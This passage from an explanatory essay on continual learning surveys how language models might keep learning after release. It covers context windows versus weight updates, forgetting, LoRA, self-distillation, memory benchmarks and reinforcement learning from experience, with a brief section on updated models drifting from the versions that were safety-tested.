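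Some of the findings support Byrnes. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model got much worse at using facts in the window. They suspect that a model uses a long context less effectively when it has no prior information about what the words in it might mean. A textbook on a subject new to the model is full of such words. On some questions, a smaller version of Gemini learned less from the window than from fine-tuning. On the largest sets of facts, the researchers gave the model only an eighth of the documents at a time, partly because longer contexts caused interference.

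A preliminary experiment with a made-up mathematical operation is the most relevant to long careers. Among other changes, the operation turned 64ˣ into x⁶⁴ and the sine of x into the "meep" of x. With only a few worked examples, the model did better when they were in the context window than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples to the window made little difference, but performance kept improving with fine-tuning. If this holds generally, the window is better for what a model learns on its first day, while changing the weights works better for what it learns over several years.

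The two methods also worked well together. The researchers had the model draw conclusions from facts in its context window, then fine-tuned it on training data that included those conclusions. In many cases this worked better than leaving the facts in the window. A model might therefore use its context to understand new material, then store what it has understood in its weights.

### Latent learning

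Storing something in the weights doesn't guarantee that a model can use it for a new purpose. In experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the food or water. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, picking up information that is useless for the present task but may help with a future one. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that neural networks mostly fail to do this.

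The researchers trained a transformer from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each of which translates 40 symbols into other symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's entries, and others used the codebook to encode a message. For some codebooks, the researchers included certain entries in the lists but never used them in an encoded message. The model could recite those entries when given the codebook's name, and it could encode messages with them if the list was in its context window. But it scored close to zero when it had to encode the same messages from memory.

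The failure almost disappeared when software placed the relevant document in the window along with a few irrelevant ones. In a maze task modelled on the rat experiments, retrieving records of earlier journeys also helped a program find objects that had never been its goal, though it did much worse than with familiar goals. Retrieval worked well only if training had included documents that taught the model to use one part of its context to interpret another. Without that training, the model scored about 12% on reversed facts and 6% on the codebooks, even with the right document in the window.

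This complicates Byrnes's view that real understanding has to be in the weights. An employee whose brain worked like the codebook model would remember everything her client had told her but could use it only for the tasks she was doing when she heard it. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people avoid this partly through *episodic memory*, the memory of particular events, which lets them recall an experience and think about it afresh. On this account, a learner needs both slow changes to its weights and a way to bring specific experiences back into its context.

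The experiments leave out the hardest part of remembering, because what the researchers call an oracle always supplied a document that contained the answer. A model at work would have to realise that something from months ago was relevant and then find it among thousands of records. Most readers of the fortress story didn't realise it was relevant, even though they had read it only minutes earlier.

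### How many new concepts a job requires

The last person to reply to Byrnes accepts that models may never build a whole field in the context window, but denies that this matters much in the near term. A model's weights already contain the concepts of statistics, programming and machine learning. This person thinks AI research still offers many improvements that need little beyond these concepts, so models trained with current methods might automate the research anyway. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly argues that in-context learning probably recombines representations a model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones.

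The TasteVal results support the reply, since the best model outpaced human experts without inventing any new component. But the models that Owen and Bye tested fell far short of rediscovering a recent training method, so some advances in AI research evidently require more than the recombination current models can do.

Most other jobs rarely require concepts that are new to everyone. A released model already has the concepts of linear algebra that a student has to build for the first time, but it lacks the accumulated detail of a particular workplace, which may be extensive without being conceptually deep. Byrnes's argument about layers applies only weakly to learning this kind of detail. The practical difficulties are more serious, because the context window has to hold the details and the model has to find the right one when it matters.

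Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually invent a method of real continual learning, consisting of code that keeps changing a network's weights. If the last reply to him is right, language models with fixed weights could do much of the research that leads to inventing that method. Byrnes doesn't conclude that language models are unintelligent or could never lead to superintelligence.

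## Methods for updating a model's weights after deployment

Updating a model's weights once after release is easy, because gradient descent works the same way as it did before release. It is much harder to keep updating them on whatever material the model encounters in its work, so that it gains new knowledge and skills without losing those it already had. This is the problem of *continual learning*.

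### How a new task overwrites an old one

Consider a network with only two weights, which computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at 1, and its output is the sum of each input times its weight. On an old task the inputs are (1, 1) and the right output is 2, so the network is correct. On a new task the inputs are (1, 0) and the right output is 3, but the network gives 1. Gradient descent changes each weight by the product of the learning rate, the shortfall in the output and that weight's input. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.5 × 2 × 1, from 1 to 2. The second doesn't change, because its input was 0. The output on the new task improves from 1 to 2, but the output on the old task goes from 2 to 3. Further steps on the new task would push the old task's output towards 4.

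The network could do both tasks correctly with weights of 3 and −1. Training on the new task alone doesn't find these weights because nothing in that task causes the algorithm to lower the second weight. When the same thing happens across a large network and destroys earlier abilities, researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting*.

A network can also become worse at learning, even if it has forgotten nothing. This is called *loss of plasticity*. One cause is that many networks contain units that output zero whenever their combined input is negative. If earlier training leaves a unit's input negative on every example, its gradient is zero, and later training may never bring it back into use. Richard Sutton's group counters loss of plasticity by continually resetting a few little-used units.

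A network that learns easily and forgets nothing may still fail to connect new information to what it learned earlier. The model trained on codebooks, for example, could reproduce entries but could not use them to encode a message, and preventing forgetting would not have fixed this.

### Replay and small added weights

The oldest remedy for forgetting is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight network, after the first step on the new task, a step on the old task lowers both weights by 0.5, to 1.5 and 0.5. This returns the old answer to 2 and leaves the new answer at 1.5, which is still better than the original 1. If the steps keep alternating, the weights approach 3 and −1.

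Replay resembles a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus stores an experience quickly and the cortex learns it gradually, mixed in with other experiences. Lampinen explains in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that replay came to seem impractical as tasks multiplied, because it usually meant storing the original examples. Researchers therefore tried other approaches, such as protecting the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. AI companies do mix old material with new when they update large models, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, but their staff choose what to include.

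*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights, the model uses

W′ = W + αBA

where B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one and α sets the size of the adjustment. For a W of 4,096 × 4,096, or about 17 million weights, B and A might be 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096. Together they have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Removing this *adapter* restores the original model exactly. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and doubts that any number of notes could turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

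Training an adapter leaves the model's original weights unchanged, but further training can overwrite what the adapter learned earlier. Using an adapter also doesn't determine what the model should train on.

### Models that write their own training data

Training a model on the new document itself, the obvious method, achieves surprisingly little. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on questions about short passages that were not included in the prompt. The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the relevant passage and 33.5% afterward.

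In the SEAL method, a model lists the implications of a passage, trains an adapter on the list and then answers questions without the passage. An outer loop of reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of list that led to good answers. Accuracy rose to 39.7% with lists written before this reinforcement learning and to 47.0% with lists written after it. Lists from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, raised accuracy to 46.3%. When the model learned 200 passages in a single training run, SEAL's accuracy was 43.8%.

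SEAL also let a model with one billion weights choose how to train itself on simple ARC puzzles. The model's success rate was 72.5%, compared with 20% without reinforcement learning. However, the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because a model of this size could solve them with the right training.

SEAL does not prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. The outer loop is also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate each list. It also needs ready-made questions about every passage, which a new employee's experience doesn't provide, although the researchers suggest that the model could write the questions too.

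### A model that learns from itself

Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations trains a model to reproduce text that it would not have written. *Self-distillation* instead trains the model on its own answers, which keeps it closer to its existing behaviour. For example, a demonstration might show how to book a meeting room with a software tool. The model first answers a booking request without the demonstration. The same model, acting as the teacher, then receives the demonstration and computes the probability of each token in that answer. Training moves the predictions the model makes without the demonstration towards the teacher's.

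Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, write the quantity to minimise as

E [ log ( P_θ(y | x) / P(y | x, c) ) ]

where x is the request, c the demonstration and y an answer that the model wrote without it. If the model gave a wrong tool name a probability of 0.5, and would have given it 0.05 after seeing the demonstration, that token adds log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes the name less likely. In practice, a variant that swaps the two distributions worked best.

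In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned to use tools, answer science questions and reason about medical cases, one skill after another. It kept each skill while learning the next when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on each skill dropped as soon as it started on another.

The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters of 2025, which its training data did not cover. Some test questions asked about a disaster directly, while others, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, required the model to use the new facts without being told they were relevant.

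| How the model got the facts | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

This is good evidence that training can connect new facts to old knowledge, at least for a collection of about 200,000 tokens. The last row assumes perfect retrieval.

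Self-distillation depends on how well the model can learn in context from a demonstration. A model with three billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, but one with seven billion did four points better, and one with 14 billion did seven points better. If the trend continues, the method should suit the largest models best. It takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains.

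### Turning a document into weights in one step

Distilling a single document can take minutes, which is too slow for an assistant that reads hundreds of them. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) at the Japanese company Sakana AI trained a second network to do the job immediately. This network takes a language model's internal activity as it reads a document and outputs a LoRA adapter. During training, the researchers adjusted the network to bring the model's answers with only the adapter closer to its answers with the document in its context. After millions of examples, the network could produce adapters for documents it had never seen.

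The language model was Gemma 2, with two billion weights. On questions about short passages, its score with the adapter was 82.5% of its score with the passage in its context window. On longer documents, the figure was about 86%, after an update that took 0.2 seconds. Conventional distillation reached about 75% and took nearly eight minutes. In a simpler test, the model with the adapter recalled a four-digit number hidden in up to 40,000 tokens of filler almost perfectly, although its context window holds only 8,000 tokens.

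Doc-to-LoRA lets a model read text with less computation, but it doesn't yet accumulate learning over a career. The adapter grows with each additional stretch of text. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that the second network operates as if every later question will concern the stored document, which would not suit an assistant with many duties.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies a similar idea to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. Given the correct text so far, the adapted model correctly predicted the next token of an unseen document 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the adapter. This shows that the approach can store text in a large model, but the test measured recitation. The paper proposes training the system on real tasks next.

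### Parts that update at different speeds

These methods all add something to a standard language model, while *Nested Learning* (2025), from Google, changes the network's design. Its model, Hope, replaces some of the usual feed-forward layers with a series of blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt to recent text but soon overwrite what they learned, while slow blocks change little and keep knowledge longer. If a fast block loses something that a slower one still holds, the model can partly recover it.

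The tests included learning a new language, answering questions about a new collection of documents and finding facts in long texts. The publication Transformer reports that Hope beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but the models had only 0.76 to 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said what he had described might be enough for continual learning, but he doubted it.

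### Written memory compared with weight updates

An agent could avoid overwriting its weights by storing what it learns in written memory instead. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent that manages this memory well doesn't strictly need weight updates. To measure how much an agent learns this way, testers have to separate what it learned after deployment from what it could already do.

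Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compare each agent with a copy of itself that starts every problem afresh. Their measure is

gain = (score with experience − score from a fresh start) / (maximum score − score from a fresh start)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points available. In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic column names. An agent that works out the naming scheme can answer later questions with fewer searches, but the names change halfway through the task.

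Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in the context window, and gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history and 8.6% with a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, at more than three times the cost. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but one such system, Mem0, matched plain context with a gain of 20.2%, though its overall score was lower. Agents often stuck to early mistaken beliefs even when feedback contradicted them. The researchers tested models from the first half of 2026 and did not try weight updates.

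Other tests find that memory helps unevenly. In *SCLATE* (2026), every memory set-up beat having no memory, but adding a special memory system to an agent's built-in notes lowered its score in 11 of 50 comparisons. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues arrange tasks so that solutions to early ones are useful in later ones. Different memory designs produce clearly different results on these sequences but hardly differ on ordinary ones, where the gains were often small and memory sometimes made agents worse. One reason, according to *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), is that a note that helps with one kind of code repair can do harm when the agent retrieves it for another. Written memory thus has its own kind of interference, but the notes remain intact, so the agent can fix the problem by retrieving them more selectively.

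*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B. It first taught the model three unrelated subjects in turn: tool use, finance and biology. A method that rewrites the model's instructions improved its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared during the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that left the model at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

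The results were different when facts changed. The study used monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. Rewriting the instructions worked best for changed facts, reaching 0.24, but lowered the score on unchanged facts from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation lowered the score on unchanged facts further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. A form of reinforcement learning updated facts with less harm, but it did badly on a third task, predicting share prices from company reports, where the reward was mostly noise.

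These results don't contradict the success with natural disasters, because learning about a new disaster adds a fact, whereas learning about a new office-holder replaces one. A teacher model that still contains the old fact may hinder the replacement. The July study also used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, a change to self-distillation that may have made this problem worse.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares notes and weights most directly. An agent encounters 25 puzzle rules from ARC-AGI-1 eight times each, with a new grid every time. It incurs a penalty for each worked example and each wrong answer. The researchers then test it on new grids for those 25 rules and on 100 rules it has never encountered, and measure how much lower its total penalty is than that of an identical agent whose memory they keep wiping.

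Qwen3.5-9B saved no measurable amount on either test when it kept its own notes. Training an adapter to imitate a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, saved 57% on familiar rules and 29% on new ones. Notes worked much better with explicit instructions to write, check and save a program for each rule. With those instructions, GPT-6 Luna saved 62% to 72% on familiar rules, depending on the agent software, but no system using notes saved a measurable amount on new rules.

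The adapter had a stronger teacher, GLM, but notes that GLM wrote for Qwen still did not help with new rules, so the teacher alone doesn't explain the difference. Part of the gain came from learning to operate the agent software, which had made the untrained model worse. The untrained model solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with the software and 31 without it, while the trained model solved 47 to 52. The experiment therefore supports Byrnes's view that changing the weights can build general skill where notes only preserve particular solutions. However, the model was small, and the researchers' attempts to train the weights without a teacher failed. This limits the result's relevance to leading models, which would usually have no stronger model to imitate once deployed.

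### Whether scale has changed the problem

Lampinen thinks that research on continual learning spent too long on forgetting in small networks. Developers now train large models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. It works partly because larger networks have more room to keep tasks apart. In the two-weight example, training on a new task with inputs (1, 0) would not harm an old task with inputs (0, 1), because the two tasks use different weights. Wider networks come closer to this situation. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, and the reduction is greater in larger models. Even when performance on an old task drops, much of the knowledge often survives in the earlier layers, and retraining the last layer can recover it.

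Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models may instead forget more. The experiments with SEAL and self-distillation also show that seven billion weights are not enough to prevent forgetting. Lampinen claims only that scale and pretraining have reduced the problem. His argument is convincing for a few large training stages that developers plan and check, but less so for thousands of small updates that nobody reviews.

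In his view, the bigger gap is in *cumulative learning*, where each thing learned makes the next easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up another quickly and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any person, yet they learn a new field less efficiently than one would expect from that much training.

Lampinen describes two possible approaches. Combining notes and retrieval with distillation into the weights may be enough, in which case the main obstacles are the cost and difficulty of updating a model often, or differently for each user. Alternatively, developers may have to remove the sharp boundary between the context window and the weights, since the brain learns across timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime. If the first approach succeeded, the model would still learn from familiar signals and by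 familiar methods, but it would do so after its release.

Predictions about when continual learning will be solved differ widely. In August 2025 Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that it is "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expected the problem to last for more than a few years. Karpathy estimated that solving it would take three to five more major papers. Liu points out that these systems still need people to prepare their data, whereas a person works out from experience what there is to learn. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

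Published results up to November 2026 do not confirm Douglas's prediction. Several methods work for a few skills or a modest collection of documents, mostly in models with fewer than 15 billion weights. None of these experiments shows a leading model improving through weight updates over months of ordinary work. But they are evidence against the idea that language models cannot learn this way, since self-distillation already lets a model learn several skills in sequence with little loss of earlier abilities.

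### Drift from the version that was tested

Developers test a model for safety before they release it, but if its weights keep changing afterwards, it can drift from the version they tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that, for such a model, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", as Transformer reports. Users could also change the model on purpose, for example by rewarding racist answers.

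Experiments on continual learning show that training can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical answers that omitted the reasoning, its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation avoided most of this shortening and raised accuracy to 43.7%, but it sometimes made models begin answers with phrases like "Based on the text" when there was no text. These experiments measured skill and style, not safety, so they do not show whether such changes make models dangerous.

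Written memory can also change how an agent behaves, but people can read the notes and delete the bad ones. An adapter is much harder to inspect, although a developer can remove it or test the adapted model before deploying it. Testing every update would limit how often a model could learn, and giving each of a million users a separate adapter would create a million versions to test. Sharing one set of weights among all users would avoid testing a separate version for each, but Lenton and colleagues note that what a system learned from one user could then reach another.

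## Reinforcement learning from an agent's own experience

In most experiments on continual learning, people supply the documents, demonstrations or questions that the model learns from. Some pioneers of reinforcement learning think that an agent should instead generate its own training material by acting and seeing what happens. The best-known advocates are Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and whose new company plans to use no human text.

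### Learning from changed expectations

A chess player may make the decisive mistake thirty moves before losing. To learn from such delayed results, an agent has to work out which of its actions mattered. *Temporal-difference learning*, which Sutton introduced in 1988, lets it learn from changes in its own expectations along the way. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it can expect from situation s onwards. After each action it applies the update

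V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where r is the reward it just received and s′ is the new situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The bracket compares what the agent expects now with what it expected one step earlier.

Suppose a delivery robot values a junction at 5 and the corridor beyond it at 10. Moving into the corridor uses energy, which counts as a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the junction's new value is

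5 + 0.5 × [−1 + 0.9 × 10 − 5] = 6.5

The robot has already revised its estimate of the junction's value before it delivers anything. At the end of the corridor it hands over a parcel and receives a reward of 12. The trip ends there, so no future value is added to the reward, and the corridor's estimated value rises from 10 to 11. On the next trip, this higher estimate raises the junction's to 7.7. After many trips the estimates approach 12 for the corridor and 9.8 for the junction, the correct values for this route.

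A robot with accurate value estimates can choose well by picking the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Most real problems have too many situations to list a value for each, so a neural network estimates the values. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) credits temporal-difference learning with superhuman performance in backgammon.

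### What AlphaZero achieved

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. Its network looks at a position and produces an estimate v of the final result and a probability p for each possible move. Before moving, AlphaZero uses these outputs to explore promising continuations, which usually leads to a better choice than the network's first guess. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

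(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result and π is the share of the search that went to each move. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the weights small.) The network therefore learns to predict who will win and which moves the search will favour. A better network then makes the next search better. Unlike the delivery robot, AlphaZero adjusts its estimates using the final result, not the next estimate.

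Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6. Its strategies also changed how people play. Silver told MIT Technology Review that the program exhibits "the essence of creativity" (*How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own*, 2019). AlphaZero's results are strong evidence that a system can discover expert knowledge nobody gave it.

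However, AlphaZero needed a great deal of practice. It played 44 million training games of chess, about 240 times as many as the 182,500 a person would play at ten games a day for 50 years.

Board games suit reinforcement learning unusually well. The rules make a perfect simulator, so a program can play millions of games quickly, and losing does no damage. Every game ends with a clear result. Even random play sometimes produces a winner, so the program has results to learn from at the start. Playing against itself then always gives it an opponent of its own strength. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems trained this way did not extend to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined.

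AlphaZero's success also doesn't show that human data holds a learner back. Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia has invested in Silver's company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that removing human games raised the Go program's rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But an intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, started from human games and reached about 4,860 with much the same algorithm and network design as the version trained without them, so most of the improvement came from other changes.

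### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton argue that training on human data can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. Good text is running out, and no text contains discoveries that people haven't made yet. They also object to rewards based on human opinion. If an expert scores an agent's advice before anyone follows it, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate.

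They expect future agents to differ from language models in four ways:

- An agent will live through one long stream of experience, in which it can pursue goals for months or years and adapt as it goes.
- It will act on the world and observe it directly, for example by running laboratory equipment, instead of mostly exchanging text with people.
- Its rewards will be *grounded*, meaning that they measure the consequences of its actions. A person who has eaten a cake can supply a grounded reward by reporting whether it was tasty, whereas an expert who only reads the recipe cannot.
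- It will plan using its own predictions of what its actions will cause, and may reason in ways unlike human language.

The last point addresses the worry that an agent could inherit human mistakes. An agent trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and more reasoning of the same kind would not correct the mistake. Silver and Sutton think the agent would have to make predictions and test them against the world.

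This proposal builds on current methods. Silver and Sutton say that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for it. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. They also count an agent's adaptation within its context window, with no change to its weights, as learning from experience. By that definition, GPT-6 Astra learned from experience when it worked out the games of ARC-AGI-3.

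### Sutton's design for a mind that never stops learning

In lecture slides, Sutton equates knowing something with being able to predict experience, so a system that has only read about cycling would know little about cycling. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed also defend the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If so, an agent's knowledge is always approximate, and the agent has to keep revising it as it encounters new parts of the world. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed consider synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

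The hypothesis is plausible, but it implies only that an agent must keep learning, not that the learning has to change its weights.

OaK is Sutton's design for an agent suited to such a world. The abstract in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists three special features. Every part of the agent learns continually. Each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns, so that some weights can change quickly while others stay nearly fixed. And the agent keeps inventing new abstractions in five steps, which a household robot can illustrate:

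1. It constructs a feature of the world that might matter, such as whether the kitchen door is open.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an *option*, a way of behaving that achieves the subtask and then stops. Here, the option is opening the door.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts what will happen if it opens the door, including the reward it will collect along the way.
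5. It plans with that model, treating "open the door" as one step instead of hundreds of small movements.

The robot can then use door-opening as part of a larger skill, such as fetching a cup. If the cycle worked at scale, it would make learning cumulative. The abstract describes a design but reports no experiment, and it doesn't establish that an agent would choose useful features from the vast number available.

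One ingredient that does have published results is *continual backpropagation*, the method Sutton's group uses to counter loss of plasticity. It scores each unit by multiplying the size of the unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent examples. The algorithm occasionally replaces the lowest-scoring units, which contribute little, with new ones. A new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so adding it doesn't immediately change the network's output. It is also protected from replacement for a while.

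Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. A network had to learn to tell two kinds of image apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers. Continual backpropagation prevented the decline.

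Sutton says the ideas behind this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The image experiment doesn't establish that, because it measured how well the network learned each new pair, not how well it remembered the old ones. The networks were also tiny compared with language models.

### Two companies with plans but no results yet

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026. Sutton called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. The lab says its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports. They therefore can't use replay, the oldest remedy for forgetting earlier learning. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real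 time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. BetaKit describes the venture as in its earliest stages.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and by September had hired six senior researchers and executives as "cofounders", as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. Huang and Lin describe its planned "superlearner" as a system that would discover everything from basic movement to new science through its own experience, without pretraining or human data. NVIDIA, which is helping to build the training system, quotes Silver as saying that researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what people know, and that the harder problem is building systems that discover new knowledge.

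Ineffable's announcements so far have covered money, staff and computing, but no experimental results. The plan is more extreme than the essay Silver wrote with Sutton, in which they expected experience to build on the breadth that models gain from human text.

The two companies also seem to disagree about simulation. Huang and Lin say that Ineffable's agent will learn in "a world built to teach it". AlphaZero's success also depended on simulation, but if the big world hypothesis is right, an agent that masters a simulated world will still be unprepared for much of the real one.

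### Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also trains a model on the results of its own attempts. But the model starts with everything it learned from human text, practises on tasks that developers chose, and normally stops changing when they release it. This training might only make a language model more reliable at things it could already do, whereas AlphaZero clearly acquired new abilities.

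Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems in 2% of attempts, but after reinforcement learning solve one in 90% of attempts and never solve the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would score 45% on average and the base model 2%. With 128 attempts, the base model would average 92% and the trained model 50%.

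Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Training on the outputs of a stronger model, by contrast, expanded the range of problems that a model could solve.

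Allowing more attempts also gives a model more chances to guess the right answer. Answers in AIME, one of the competitions Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts.

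Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the base model's successful solutions to 25 hard questions from one test and found that, for 24 of the questions, at least one solution used valid reasoning. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests. Guessing therefore weakens their result in mathematics but doesn't explain all of it.

The way these algorithms compare attempts helps explain why they might fail to add abilities. In a simple version, the model makes eight attempts at a problem and the algorithm subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If one attempt succeeds, it gets 7/8 and the others get −1/8, so training favours the successful method. If all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out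 that the problems that most require new kinds of reasoning therefore give no signal. It argues that a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems, can overcome this.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning adds abilities depends on what the base model can already do. In experiments with three small language models, some could reliably carry out every step of a task but still failed to learn the whole, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest number of demonstrations of how to combine the steps, reinforcement learning brought large gains. For example, a model that picks the right step a tenth of the time will complete a five-step task about once in 100,000 attempts. If demonstrations raise that rate to half, it will succeed about once in 32.

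*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a more negative result from a stricter test. The test was in a small programming language that the base model could not use at all, so pretraining could not help. Demonstrations taught the model to combine operations, but only when no shorter program could solve the same task. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it. However, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning did teach models to apply one text function to the output of another.

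These findings conflict less than they seem to. Reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it occasionally gets right, and each success can bring a harder task within reach. AlphaZero also learned this way, but it could start from random moves because even badly played games have winners, while bad attempts at a proof almost never succeed.

The claim that an ability was "already in the base model" also means less as the number of attempts grows. Yue and colleagues accept that random typing would eventually produce any solution. Their finding is meaningful because they used at most a thousand or so attempts, but nobody has shown that a base model could refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis in any feasible number. The studies tested small or medium-sized models, and leading developers can do far more training. The results do support the narrower criticism that current methods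 depend on somebody supplying demonstrations or easier problems when a field is new to the model.

### Byrnes's brain-like alternative

Steven Byrnes, who argued that context windows can't replace changes to the weights, expects human-level AI to resemble the brain's own form of reinforcement learning. On his account, most of the brain starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life. It builds a world model by predicting what it will sense, and it learns to judge which thoughts and plans are promising. A smaller part, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved circuits that supply innate rewards, including those behind hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for others' approval.

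Such a system is *model-based*, because it can try out a plan in its world model before acting. For example, someone thinking of asking a neighbour for help might imagine the conversation, feel that it would go badly and drop the idea. If she asks anyway and the neighbour is kind, the pleasant surprise changes how she judges similar plans, much as the parcel changed the robot's estimate of the corridor. World models are also central to the JEPA designs that Yann LeCun favours.

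People are the main evidence for this approach, since they learn new fields from modest amounts of experience. But nobody has built the learning algorithm that Byrnes describes, and neuroscientists don't yet know how the innate social rewards work. People also learn most of what they know from other people. A child who grew up alone would have the same innate rewards but would not invent calculus, so people are an imperfect example of learning from one's own experience.

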